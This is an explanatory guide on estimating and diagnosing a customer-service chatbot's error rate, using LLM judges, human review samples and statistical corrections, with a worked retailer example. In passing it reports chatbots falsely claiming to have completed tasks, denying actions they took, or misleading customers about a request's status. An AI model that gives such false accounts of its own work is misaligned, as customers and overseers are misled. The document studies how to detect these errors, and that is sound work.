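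A high accuracy score for such methods can be misleading when errors are rare. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that SAC3, a detector that compares answers, was 86–90% accurate on a mental-health chatbot's replies without finding a single hallucination, because it labelled every reply as fine and most of them were. On the retailer's conversations, a check that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

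### An LLM judge with the policy and the transcript

The retailer can give an LLM judge much the same material as a human reviewer, including the whole conversation, the order record, the returns policy and the six questions on the review form. The judge can then look for missing exceptions and wrong refusals, which a support check does not cover.

AI judges do well when the question is narrow and someone has already worked out the right answer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on general-knowledge answers that people had labelled. The model missed only 4 of 873 wrong answers, but it also rejected 83 of 980 right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a judge and human annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about 522 summaries of support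 cases. Compared against an expert's verdicts, the judge did better than the annotators on almost every measure.

Company rules can be much harder for an automated judge to check. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could tell when a flight-booking chatbot had broken any of four rules, such as getting the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases and disagreed on only one, so the rules were clear enough to people. They found violations in 20% of cases, while the judge flagged 77%. It caught 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of its flags were right. Its verdicts still matched more than 90% of the time when the team ran it repeatedly on the same conversations, so consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

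An automated judge can be much more reliable on some questions than on others. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), two automated judges and a person read conversations with banking chatbots. Both judges agreed closely with the person on whether the chatbot had denied an action that it had in fact taken (kappas of 0.81 and 0.92), but hardly at all on whether it had misled the customer about the status of a request (kappas of 0.09 or lower). *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, reports a kappa of 0.40 for groundedness but 0.14 for correctness. The judge also rated correctness higher than people did, averaging 1.44 out of 2 against their 1.24.

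Figures from real customer service are scarcer. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated judge built at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and tested on 5,000 examples that people had labelled. Its accuracy was 82.6% for hallucinations and 91.7% for serious business risks, such as promising too much. A retailer also needs to know how many of the mistakes were misses and how many were false alarms, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

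Judges are particularly poor at detecting false success. Given one conversation in which the chatbot falsely claimed to have completed a task and one in which it really had, the best judge Advani tested would rank them correctly only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages misled the judges, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. The retailer should therefore use code that reads the log, rather than a judge, to check claims like "I've registered your return".

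### An error that every check can miss

Suppose the old returns article is still in the knowledge base. The chatbot tells a customer to send back opened headphones and links to the article. The link works, and code confirms that the 14-day period in the reply matches the article. A check for source support finds a passage behind every statement, and ten repeated runs give consistent answers. An LLM judge given the same article as its policy also approves the reply.

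Biswas and Vernier state that their check assumes the passages are correct. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) gives the same warning about its own tool. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports a test of question-answering systems for retail staff in which 9,595 of 16,800 answers were wrong, and 4,145 of those wrong answers (43%) passed a support check. Outdated documents won't have caused all of these errors, because a system can also retrieve incomplete evidence or answer the wrong question from the right evidence.

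Outdated documents can mislead more capable models too. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform policy had changed. They took questions that models answered correctly on their own and added an outdated document. Even with no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

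The retailer can reduce the risk by giving the judge the policy from its dated archive instead of the passages that the chatbot used. It should also spell out when each rule ended. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone made little difference to models' answers. But after they spelled out when the old guidance stopped applying, one large model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases and another in 47. The models were answering questions, but a judge also has to tell current rules from old ones.

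Code can also check whether the retrieved documents were current on the date of the decision, as in *AuditKIT* (2026). This check works only if someone recorded that the old article had expired, and the fault arose because nobody had withdrawn it. A reviewer who consults the archive while reading the random sample can still find the error, and so can a warehouse worker who wonders why so many opened headphones are arriving.

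### DoorDash's arrangement in 2024

DoorDash combined several of these checks in a two-stage guardrail for its delivery workers' chatbot, described in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024). First, a cheap similarity check compared each reply with successive stretches of the help article. If the reply was similar enough, it could go out. Otherwise, a language model checked whether the article supported the reply, whether the reply fitted the conversation and whether it followed company policy. If the reply failed this check, the system could try again or bring in a human agent. DoorDash had earlier tested a more sophisticated check, but found it too slow and expensive.

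The team used an LLM judge to check the quality of retrieval, accuracy, language, coherence and relevance afterwards. They first gave it open-ended questions, looked for common problems in its answers, and turned those into fixed questions or simple rules. People also read a random sample of transcripts, and the team used their verdicts to keep the automated system calibrated.

DoorDash reported that the guardrail cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance issues by 99%. Jia and colleagues don't give the original rates or explain how they counted, so another company can't expect the same improvement. A similarity score may also fail to separate "You can return opened headphones" from "You can't return opened headphones" because the sentences are almost identical. A reply that closely follows an outdated article never reaches the second check.

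### Calibrating a judge

Before relying on an LLM judge, the retailer has to measure how often the judge is wrong. The retailer's reviewers have already marked 1,000 conversations this month, so it can use those as a calibration set and run the judge on them. The set has to include conversations that the judge passes, because only those can contain errors it missed.

Staff compare the judge's verdicts with the reviewer's and read every conversation on which the two differ. Sometimes the reviewer is wrong, and sometimes the judge is, as when it treats "You may want to keep the box" as an invented rule. Often both lack information. In the banking test, neither the person's coding sheet nor the judge's first instructions showed that the bank had already checked the customer's identity. The researchers later corrected nine of the human verdicts. The judges also kept marking as misleading a sentence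 that the bank's manual required the chatbot to use.

Staff then revise the judge's instructions, perhaps by adding the order record or an example of an acceptable suggestion, and run the judge again. They repeat this until reviewing the remaining mismatches no longer leads to useful changes. For the final measurement, they need conversations that they didn't use for the revisions, because they have already tuned the judge to pass the earlier ones.

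ByteDance's training process shows how easily a judge model's misses can go unnoticed. People checked the replies that the judge flagged as hallucinations, and false alarms became training examples. Other language models checked the replies it passed, and the team discarded any example on which the models disagreed. This is a cheap way to reduce false alarms. But nobody read the replies that the judge had passed, and its misses were most likely to be among the discarded examples. The 5,000 human-labelled examples are a better guide to the judge's performance.

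A judge's sensitivity is hard to estimate with precision because the calibration set contains so few errors. Suppose the judge catches 32 of the 40 errors that reviewers found in the 500 high-stakes conversations. Its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 65% to 90%. If it also flags 23 of the 460 correct conversations, its false-alarm rate is 5%, with a much narrower interval of 3.4% to 7.4%. Pooling several months' samples would make the sensitivity estimate more precise, provided that neither the chatbot nor the judge had changed.

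The retailer should recalibrate the judge whenever the chatbot, the judge's model or the judge's instructions change, and periodically even if nothing seems to have changed. Results from one set of conversations may not hold for another. The mental-health judge that found 9.3% of hallucinations in one dataset found only 1.6% in another.

*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox made these checks routine for Dash, its workplace assistant. Every few weeks, staff labelled a sample of outputs by hand and compared their labels with the judge's. If the judge had drifted from the human standard, they changed its instructions or its model. Before each release, engineers also reviewed 5–10% of the stored test cases by hand. Kulkarni and colleagues advise keeping a record of each version of the judge's instructions,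 as software teams do with code.

### Hints from customers

Customers sometimes reveal an error that no automated check has found. The signals differ in what they are good for.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Errors that cost the customer money or time | It may arrive weeks later and not mention the chatbot |
| Second contact about the same order | Wrong delivery dates, returns that the chatbot never registered | The customer may simply have a new question |
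| Thumbs down | Irrelevant or confusing replies | Customers also dislike correct refusals |
| Request for a person | Repeated misunderstandings | Some customers want a person whatever the chatbot says |

Ratings are rare. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of a coding assistant rated about 0.6% of its replies, and roughly 2% of conversations had at least one rating. If the retailer's customers also left ratings in about 2% of conversations, whether or not the answers were right, only about 120 of the 6,000 faulty conversations would have a rating, and many of those ratings could be thumbs up.

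Even clear dissatisfaction often has nothing to do with accuracy. In *WildFeedback* (2024), an older analysis of chatbot conversations, factual errors accounted for only about a fifth of the cases in which users expressed dissatisfaction. Behaviour is also ambiguous. *UXBench* (2026) notes that someone might share a reply because they like it or want to complain about it.

A bigger problem is that customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to send any signal. If the warehouse later rejects the headphones, the customer may complain by email, but the retailer will learn of the chatbot's error only if it uses the order number to link the email to the conversation.

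In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), people were more satisfied with answers they believed were correct, but they couldn't reliably identify the ones with factual errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot gave them a wrong one. If these findings hold for customers, a popular chatbot could mislead more of them while receiving fewer complaints.

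Even people who notice a problem may not report it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that users often gave up on a conversation when the chatbot kept missing the point, and that they passed on its answers with little checking when they were under deadline pressure or little was at stake. A customer who closes the chat may therefore be satisfied, misled or fed up.

Records of what happened next can be more useful than opinions. NatWest's advisers didn't consistently give feedback on the AI-written summaries, so the bank began tracking their edits. In one two-week analysis, they left 89% of summaries unchanged and made major corrections to 1%, though some may have gone unchanged because the adviser hadn't read them closely. The retailer could look for conversations in which an agent later contradicted the chatbot, and for returns that the chatbot approved but the warehouse rejected. To find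 wrong refusals, it could use code to list every customer whose return the chatbot refused even though the order was still within the return period.

### What 19,500 flags are worth

Suppose the retailer runs its judge on all 300,000 conversations. With a sensitivity of 80%, the judge flags 4,800 of the 6,000 faulty conversations and misses 1,200. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 14,700 of the 294,000 correct ones. Only about a quarter of the 19,500 flags are right, because there are 49 correct conversations for every faulty one.

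Reading all the flagged conversations at six minutes each would take 1,950 hours, the work of about 15 full-time staff. The reviewers' 100 hours already go to the random sample, so the retailer would need extra time to read any flagged conversations. With 20 more hours, reviewers could read 200 of them and would find about 49 errors, compared with about four in 200 conversations drawn at random.

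They can do better by starting with the high-stakes conversations. If the judge is equally accurate on all topics, it produces 3,300 flags on these conversations, of which 1,920 (58%) are right. Only 18% of its 16,200 flags on other topics are right, because errors are less common there.

If the judge scores how suspicious each conversation is, the retailer can also change the threshold, which is the score above which the judge flags a conversation. The middle row of the table shows the judge described above, and the other two rows show what a lower and a higher threshold might do.

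| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Conversations flagged | Flags that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 90% | 15% | 49,500 | 5,400 (11%) | 600 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 19,500 | 4,800 (25%) | 1,200 |
| High | 50% | 1% | 5,940 | 3,000 (51%) | 3,000 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 30,000 flags and finds 600 more errors, or one in every 50 extra conversations. Reviewers would find errors at the same rate by reading at random. The high threshold makes better use of a reviewer's time but misses half the errors, so it suits a team that can read only a few hundred flagged conversations.

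Advani measured this trade-off with a simple detector that looks for word patterns typical of false success. When it flagged 5% of customer service conversations, it found 51% of the false successes, and 72% of its flags were right. When it flagged 20%, it found 89%, but only 31% of its flags were right. Advani reports that the best LLM judge did far worse, finding only 13% of false successes when it flagged 10% of conversations. That comparison is unfair, because false successes seem to have made up nearly half of the judge's test set, so flagging 10% could not have found much more than a fifth of them. The detector also needs training examples from the business where it will run. Its performance fell sharply when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

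Grouping the flags saves more reading than adjusting the threshold. Software can group them by the policy line the judge cites or the sentence it flags. Reviewers can then read three conversations from each of the 50 largest groups in 15 hours. If 700 flags concern the same sentence about restocking fees, three conversations are usually enough to show whether the chatbot or the judge applied the rule incorrectly.

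The 1,200 missed errors won't be spread evenly across topics. A judge that relies on the outdated returns article could miss all of the roughly 950 conversations in which the article causes errors each month, however low the threshold. The retailer also can't use the number of flags as an error count, since 19,500 is more than three times the true number of errors. To correct the count, the retailer needs people to read and judge both flagged and unflagged conversations.

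## Estimating the true error rate from human labels and automated flags

The retailer's LLM judge flags 6.5% of conversations, but only 2% contain a material error, so the flagged share is a poor estimate of the error rate. Even if the chatbot stopped making mistakes, the flagged share would fall only to 5%, the judge's false-alarm rate.

The reviewers' verdicts are much more reliable but cover only 1,000 conversations, so the interval from a simple random sample runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. Several statistical methods combine these verdicts with the judge's flags. The choice of method matters a lot when errors are rare, and the oldest method can give a worse estimate than the reviewers' verdicts alone.

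### Correcting the flagged share

Some flags fall on wrong answers and some on right ones. If θ is the true error rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, then:

flagged share = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

For the retailer, that is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.065. Solving for θ gives:

error rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives the correct rate, (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 2%. It is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

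The denominator, 0.75 here, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags right and wrong answers equally often. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that the difference between two flagged shares is the real difference in error rate multiplied by J. If the retailer halved its error rate from 2% to 1%, the flagged share would fall by 0.75 percentage points, to 5.75%.

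The corrected error rate depends heavily on an accurate false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate is 4% instead of 5%, the same 6.5% of flags implies an error rate of 3.3%, or nearly 10,000 faulty conversations instead of 6,000. If it is 7%, the corrected error rate is below zero. Sensitivity matters much less: using 70% instead of 80% raises the estimate from 2% to 2.3%, and using 90% lowers it to 1.8%. An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate about 49 times as much as the same error in sensitivity, because there are 49 right answers for every wrong one.

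Corrected rates sometimes fall below zero or above 100%, which is impossible for a true rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of its judge's error rates for a film catalogue from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores exceeded 100%, and for 28 of those the whole 95% interval was above 100%. The paper treats those scores as a sign that the calibration had failed, not as estimates. A retailer that gets a negative error rate should do the same instead of rounding it up to zero.

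Pinterest has a similar problem when it estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, point out that if 0.1% of views are violations and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, roughly half of the detections are false. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The retailer's false-alarm rate is 77% of its measured rate, so it can't report the flagged share without the correction.

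Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether the error rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into a threshold for the share of conversations flagged. For a limit of 3%, the retailer's threshold would be 5% + 0.75 × 3% = 7.25%, and the flagged share would have to be far enough below that to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. This method is still fragile, because a one-point mistake in the false-alarm rate moves the threshold by almost a point.

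### An interval that includes the judge's uncertainty

With 300,000 conversations, the flagged share is almost free of sampling error, and an interval based on it alone would look wonderfully precise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate an interval that also counts the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They define sensitivity as the share of *correct* answers that the judge accepts, which is one minus the false-alarm rate used here. Their specificity is this retailer's sensitivity. In the retailer's terms, the variance of the corrected error rate is roughly:

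[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₁ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₂] / J²

F is the flagged share, n is the number of conversations the judge marked, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues add slight adjustments for small samples. In their simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

Suppose the retailer's calibration set is a simple random sample with 980 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The formula gives a standard error of 0.94 percentage points, and 93% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. If the retailer ignored the judge and counted the errors in those 1,000 conversations, the standard error would be 0.44 points. The correction would need about 4,600 labelled conversations to get the standard error that low.

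Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a better estimate than human reading alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was accurate enough, though a small model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. If the retailer's judge catches 80% of errors and the chatbot's true error rate is 2%, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.9% for the correction to help.

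One of their examples could easily mislead a retailer. With a judge that flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, about 200 labels give an interval 0.1 (10 percentage points) wide. That might be narrow enough for a system that fails half the time, but it is useless for an error rate of 2%. The example is also favourable, because its corrected error rate is 100% and the interval can't extend any higher. For the retailer, labelling 100 right and 100 wrong answers would give a margin of ±5.6 percentage points.

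An operator can shorten the interval by choosing how many right and wrong answers to label. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then setting the ratio of wrong to right answers at about F/(1 − F) × √((1 − s)/f). For the retailer, this means 122 wrong answers and 878 right ones. But the rule assumes that the judge is almost always right, so that the flagged share is close to the error rate. Here the flagged share is three times the error rate. Minimising the full formula instead gives about 36 wrong answers and 964 right ones, which is hardly better than the 20 and 980 that a random sample provides.

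### Using flags to adjust the reviewers' count

Prediction-powered inference starts from the reviewers' count and uses the judge to correct for an unlucky draw. Suppose reviewers find 22 errors in a simple random sample of 1,000 conversations. The judge flagged 7.0% of the sample but 6.5% of all conversations, so the sample contains slightly too many suspicious conversations and probably slightly too many errors. The adjusted estimate is:

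2.2% + 0.24 × (6.5% − 7.0%) = 2.08%

The weight of 0.24 is the difference in error rate between flagged conversations (about 24.6%) and unflagged ones (about 0.4%). Each extra flagged conversation in the sample therefore adds about 0.24 errors. The sample has five too many, which account for 1.2 of the 22 errors.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original method, which requires no assumptions about the model making the predictions and in effect uses a weight of 1. That would give the retailer an estimate of 1.7% with a standard error of 0.71 points, which is less precise than the reviewers' count alone. *PPI++* (2023) describes this weakness and uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero and the estimate is the same as the reviewers' count.

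Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even the original version is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned weight and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is most of the possible range from 0 to 1.

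For the retailer, the tuned weight cuts the standard error only from 0.44 to 0.40 points. Getting the same reduction from reviewers alone would take about 220 extra readings, or 22 hours, so the weighting is useful, but it doesn't replace many reviewers. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, the number of human readings can't fall below n(1 − R²), however many conversations the judge marks. Here n is the number needed without a judge, and R² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers'. The retailer's R² is 0.18, so matching the precision of 1,000 readings without the judge still takes about 820.

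A judge with a higher J doesn't always give a more precise estimate. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest J, and in their simulations this picked the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, against 62% for the popular F1 score. But the true rates in those simulations ranged from 1% to 50%, and false alarms matter more when the true rate is as low as 2%. The retailer's usual threshold, with 80% sensitivity and 5% false alarms, has a J of 0.75. The high threshold, with 50% sensitivity and 1% false alarms, has a J of only 0.49 but gives the more precise estimate, with an R² of 0.24. Pinterest similarly tunes its labelling model to produce few false alarms, as long as it still finds enough violations.

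### Letting the judge decide how much to read

The automated judge is more useful when it runs before the reviewers start reading. In two-phase sampling, the judge first marks every conversation as flagged or unflagged, and reviewers then read a random sample of each group, at different rates. This is stratified sampling, with the judge's verdicts defining the strata.

If reviewers read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations, they find about 123 errors in the first group and two in the second. That gives them 125 errors to learn from, compared with about 20 in a simple random sample of 1,000. Each flagged conversation they read represents 39 conversations and each unflagged one represents 561, so the estimated total is 123 × 39 + 2 × 561 = 5,919 errors, or 1.97%. The standard error is 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for the simple random sample, which would need about 2,200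 conversations to be as precise.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* points out that a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the operator sets the chance of selecting each conversation. For this to hold, reviewers have to read a random selection of the flags, not three from each large group of similar ones.

The estimate depends heavily on the two errors in unflagged conversations. There is a 12% chance that reviewers find none, in which case the estimate drops to 1.6% and the textbook formula gives a margin of error that is far too small. With the proper weights, the judge's sensitivity is 81%. The unweighted figure of 98%, based on the judge flagging 123 of the 125 errors in the sample, is too high.

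Pinterest uses a finer version of this method, with risk scores from separate safety models instead of yes-or-no flags. An item's chance of selection depends on its score and number of views. Dobi and colleagues report that this puts 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as selecting by views alone. In a simulation, selecting in proportion to the score narrowed the interval by 46%, but using the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights.

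For the retailer, splitting the readings only by the judge's verdict has a serious drawback. If the judge can't detect the outdated returns article, all the resulting errors are in unflagged conversations, of which reviewers now read one in 561. The article would mislead an average of about 560 customers before a reviewer saw an example, compared with 60 when half of the readings go to high-stakes topics. The retailer can largely avoid this by using both topic and verdict:

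| Group | Conversations | Read | Errors found, on average | Conversations each error represents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes, flagged | 3,300 | 100 | 58 | 33 |
| High-stakes, not flagged | 26,700 | 300 | 5 | 89 |
| Other topics, flagged | 16,200 | 150 | 27 | 108 |
| Other topics, not flagged | 253,800 | 450 | 1 | 564 |

An average of 89 customers are now misled before a reviewer reads an example. The margin for high-stakes conversations falls from 2.4 to about 1.7 points. For all conversations, combining the Wilson intervals of the four groups gives about 1.6% to 2.9%. This is narrower than 1.3% to 3.1%, but by less than expected from the standard errors, because the last group contributes only one error.

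### Comparing the chatbot before and after a fix

Calibrating a judge takes a lot of reading, so an operator may want to measure its error rates once and keep using them. Lee and colleagues give an argument for doing so: the Rogan-Gladen correction, unlike prediction-powered inference with old labels, remains unbiased when the chatbot's error rate changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same. A fix that makes the chatbot wrong less often might seem to change only the chatbot's error rate.

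But an update can also change how the chatbot writes, and therefore how often the judge flags its conversations. Suppose a fix lowers the retailer's error rate from 2% to 1.5%, but the new version adds more friendly suggestions, such as "You may want to keep the box." The judge wrongly flags some of these as invented rules, and its false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%. It now flags 7.1% of conversations. Using the old calibration, the retailer calculates a corrected error rate of (0.071 − 0.05)/0.75 = 2.8% and wrongly concludes that the chatbot has got worse.

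When the retailer uses the same calibration for both months, the false-alarm rate cancels out of the subtraction, and the estimated change is the change in the flagged share divided by J. With 300,000 conversations a month, the flagged share is precise to within 0.1 points, so the interval around the estimated change is narrow even though the estimate is wrong.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key, so their true accuracy was known. LLM judges read the models' reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the right one. The shared calibration used labelled answers from Qwen only. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large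 was the judge.

| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---:|---:|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

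In biology, the shared correction turned a lead of about 5 points into a deficit of 33, further from the truth than the raw verdicts. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Separate calibration with Rogan-Gladen avoided a confident mistake, but its interval was too wide to be useful, even with twice as many labels. Prediction-powered inference correctly estimated the direction of the difference but not its size.

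Fiedler recommends comparing J for the two systems before sharing a calibration. A clear difference is a good reason not to share, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In maths, J was 0.52 for one system and 0.40 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero, yet using the shared correction still produced a false gap between the systems. Those models were much less accurate than the retailer's chatbot, but sharing is also risky when errors are rare, because a small change in false alarms can then outweigh the whole improvement.

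The retailer should therefore read a new sample after each fix and base each month's estimate on that month's labels. If it reads 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations before a fix and the same number after, the margin for the change is about ±0.8 points. It would probably detect a fall from 2% to 1%, but probably not a fall to 1.5%. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) reports that even with Pinterest's much larger samples, a single measurement usually can't distinguish relative changes of 2–5% from noise.

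### When the judge's error rates are known only within bounds

A small calibration set can rule out implausible values for a judge's error rates, even though it can't establish the rates exactly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to set a range for each rate. If the judge flagged 16 of 20 wrong answers and 49 of 980 right ones, the ranges are roughly 67–87% for sensitivity and 4.3–5.9% for false alarms. The method then searches within those ranges for the combination of sensitivity, false-alarm rate and the chatbot's error rate that makes all the observed verdicts most likely.

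The bounds make the estimate less sensitive to odd samples but add some bias. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) was up to about 9% lower than that of the best methods without strata. When Shen and colleagues also grouped the items by the judge's confidence, it was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. For a team with 1,000 labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to adding about 100 labels.

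These are 75% ranges, so each can easily miss the true value. If a range stays wrong, collecting more flags won't remove the bias, and when errors are rare, a wrong range for false alarms does by far the most harm. The method also uses the same labels to set the ranges and make the estimate. This worked in the experiments, but the paper's theory doesn't cover it. The method makes sense for a new topic with perhaps 100 labelled conversations, as long as the operator also reports the plain count.

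### Choosing a method and reporting the result

The choice depends mainly on which labels the retailer has, and whether it can still decide what reviewers read.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| The judge has marked every conversation and reviewers haven't started | Two-phase sampling, split by topic as well |
| Reviewers have already read a simple random sample | Reviewers' count, adjusted with a tuned weight |
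| There are few labels, but the judge is fairly accurate | Bounded-judge method, reported beside the plain count |
| There are no new labels, and the chatbot and judge haven't changed | Rogan-Gladen, if the false-alarm rate is well below the error rate and precisely measured |

In the last situation, a retailer whose judge raises 5% false alarms should report no new estimate until reviewers have read a new sample.

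Fiedler's checklist for reports includes the correction method, the source and size of the calibration set, the sources of uncertainty that the interval accounts for, and the judge's error rates with their own intervals. If those rates look poor, the operator should make a weaker claim rather than search for the method that gives the most flattering result.

The retailer could write in its monthly report: "We estimate that 1.9% of conversations, about 5,800, contained a material error (95% interval: 1.6% to 2.9%). Reviewers read 1,000 conversations, drawn at random from four groups based on topic and the judge's verdict. The judge caught an estimated 83% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct conversations. The interval does not account for reviewers' mistakes."

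The last sentence matters because every method here treats the reviewers' verdicts as the truth. If reviewers catch only three-quarters of errors, the true rate is about 2.6%. But if they also mark 0.5% of correct conversations as wrong, they add almost 1,500 false errors to the monthly estimate. A test with 40 known correct answers is too small to detect a rate that low. The retailer therefore has its policy team confirm each of the 90 or so conversations marked as wrong, which takes about nine hours. It can then divide the confirmed rate by the reviewers' measured sensitivity and publish the result beside the unadjusted rate.

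## Tracing an error to its cause and changing the system

The retailer can now estimate how many conversations go wrong, but it can't reduce that number without knowing why. The same wrong answer about opened headphones could come from an outdated article, a failed search or the model itself. An editor can correct an article in an afternoon, while a fault in the model may take engineers months to fix.

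Guessing the cause of an error from the chatbot's reply alone is risky. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes three language models that asked a sensible question, received the answer and then asked again in 45–67% of test runs. The repetition occurred because the surrounding software never showed the models their own earlier question, though it looked like a fault in the models themselves. Adding the question to the input of two of the models eliminated the repetition.

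### The order of diagnosis

The chatbot's log should contain the customer's messages, the passages that the search returned, the passages that reached the model, every tool call with its result, and the reply. With this log and the reviewer's correct answer, an investigator can ask five questions:

1. Did a tool fail or return bad data, such as the wrong delivery date?
2. Did the passages in the model's input contain everything that a correct answer needed?
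3. If not, was the missing information anywhere in the knowledge base?
4. If the passages were sufficient, did the model use them properly?
5. Should the chatbot have declined, asked a question or handed the conversation over?

Jiang and colleagues at Argonne use a similar order in the software that diagnoses failures in their supercomputer chatbot. They check the search before the model because when the search returns poor passages, the answer will usually be inaccurate and incomplete too, and anyone who started with the answer would blame the model. They also hide the answer from the language model that judges the passages, so that a bad answer can't make good passages look inadequate.

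The investigator should search the knowledge base for the missing information using several different wordings, since the customer's wording has already failed. If the information is there, engineers need to improve the search, and if it isn't, someone needs to write an article that includes it. It is also possible that the search found the right passage but the software left it out of the model's final input, perhaps because there wasn't room. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure.

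This procedure can miss an outdated article, because the article seems to contain everything needed for the answer. The investigator therefore has to compare the passages with the policy in the dated archive and search the knowledge base for anything that contradicts the policy.

One conversation can contain several faults. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan diagnoses customer service errors at Keeta, its food-delivery business. The team assigns each failure to the earliest fault. If an order lookup returns the wrong item and the model then makes its own mistake, they repair the lookup first, because the model was already working from bad data. Where they can, they replay the conversation and change only the model, the instructions or the tool. If this doesn't isolate the cause, they record it as unknown or as a combination.

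Replaying many conversations can show that an expensive repair would barely help. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a financial company's chatbot on 309 questions. The search put the right help article among its top 50 results for 97% of the questions, but the ranking software put it first for only 56%. The language model then picked the right article for 81%. Switching to another language model changed that figure by less than one percentage point, so the team worked on the ranking instead.

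On 200 test conversations the team had set aside, retraining the ranking software raised the share that were fully correct from 86.5% to 88.5%. Retraining only the model that makes the final choice raised it to 90.5%, and retraining both raised it to 92.5%. A difference of two percentage points is only four conversations, and Wu and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. Still, the diagnosis was more useful for ruling out a simple change of model than for predicting which of the other repairs would help most.

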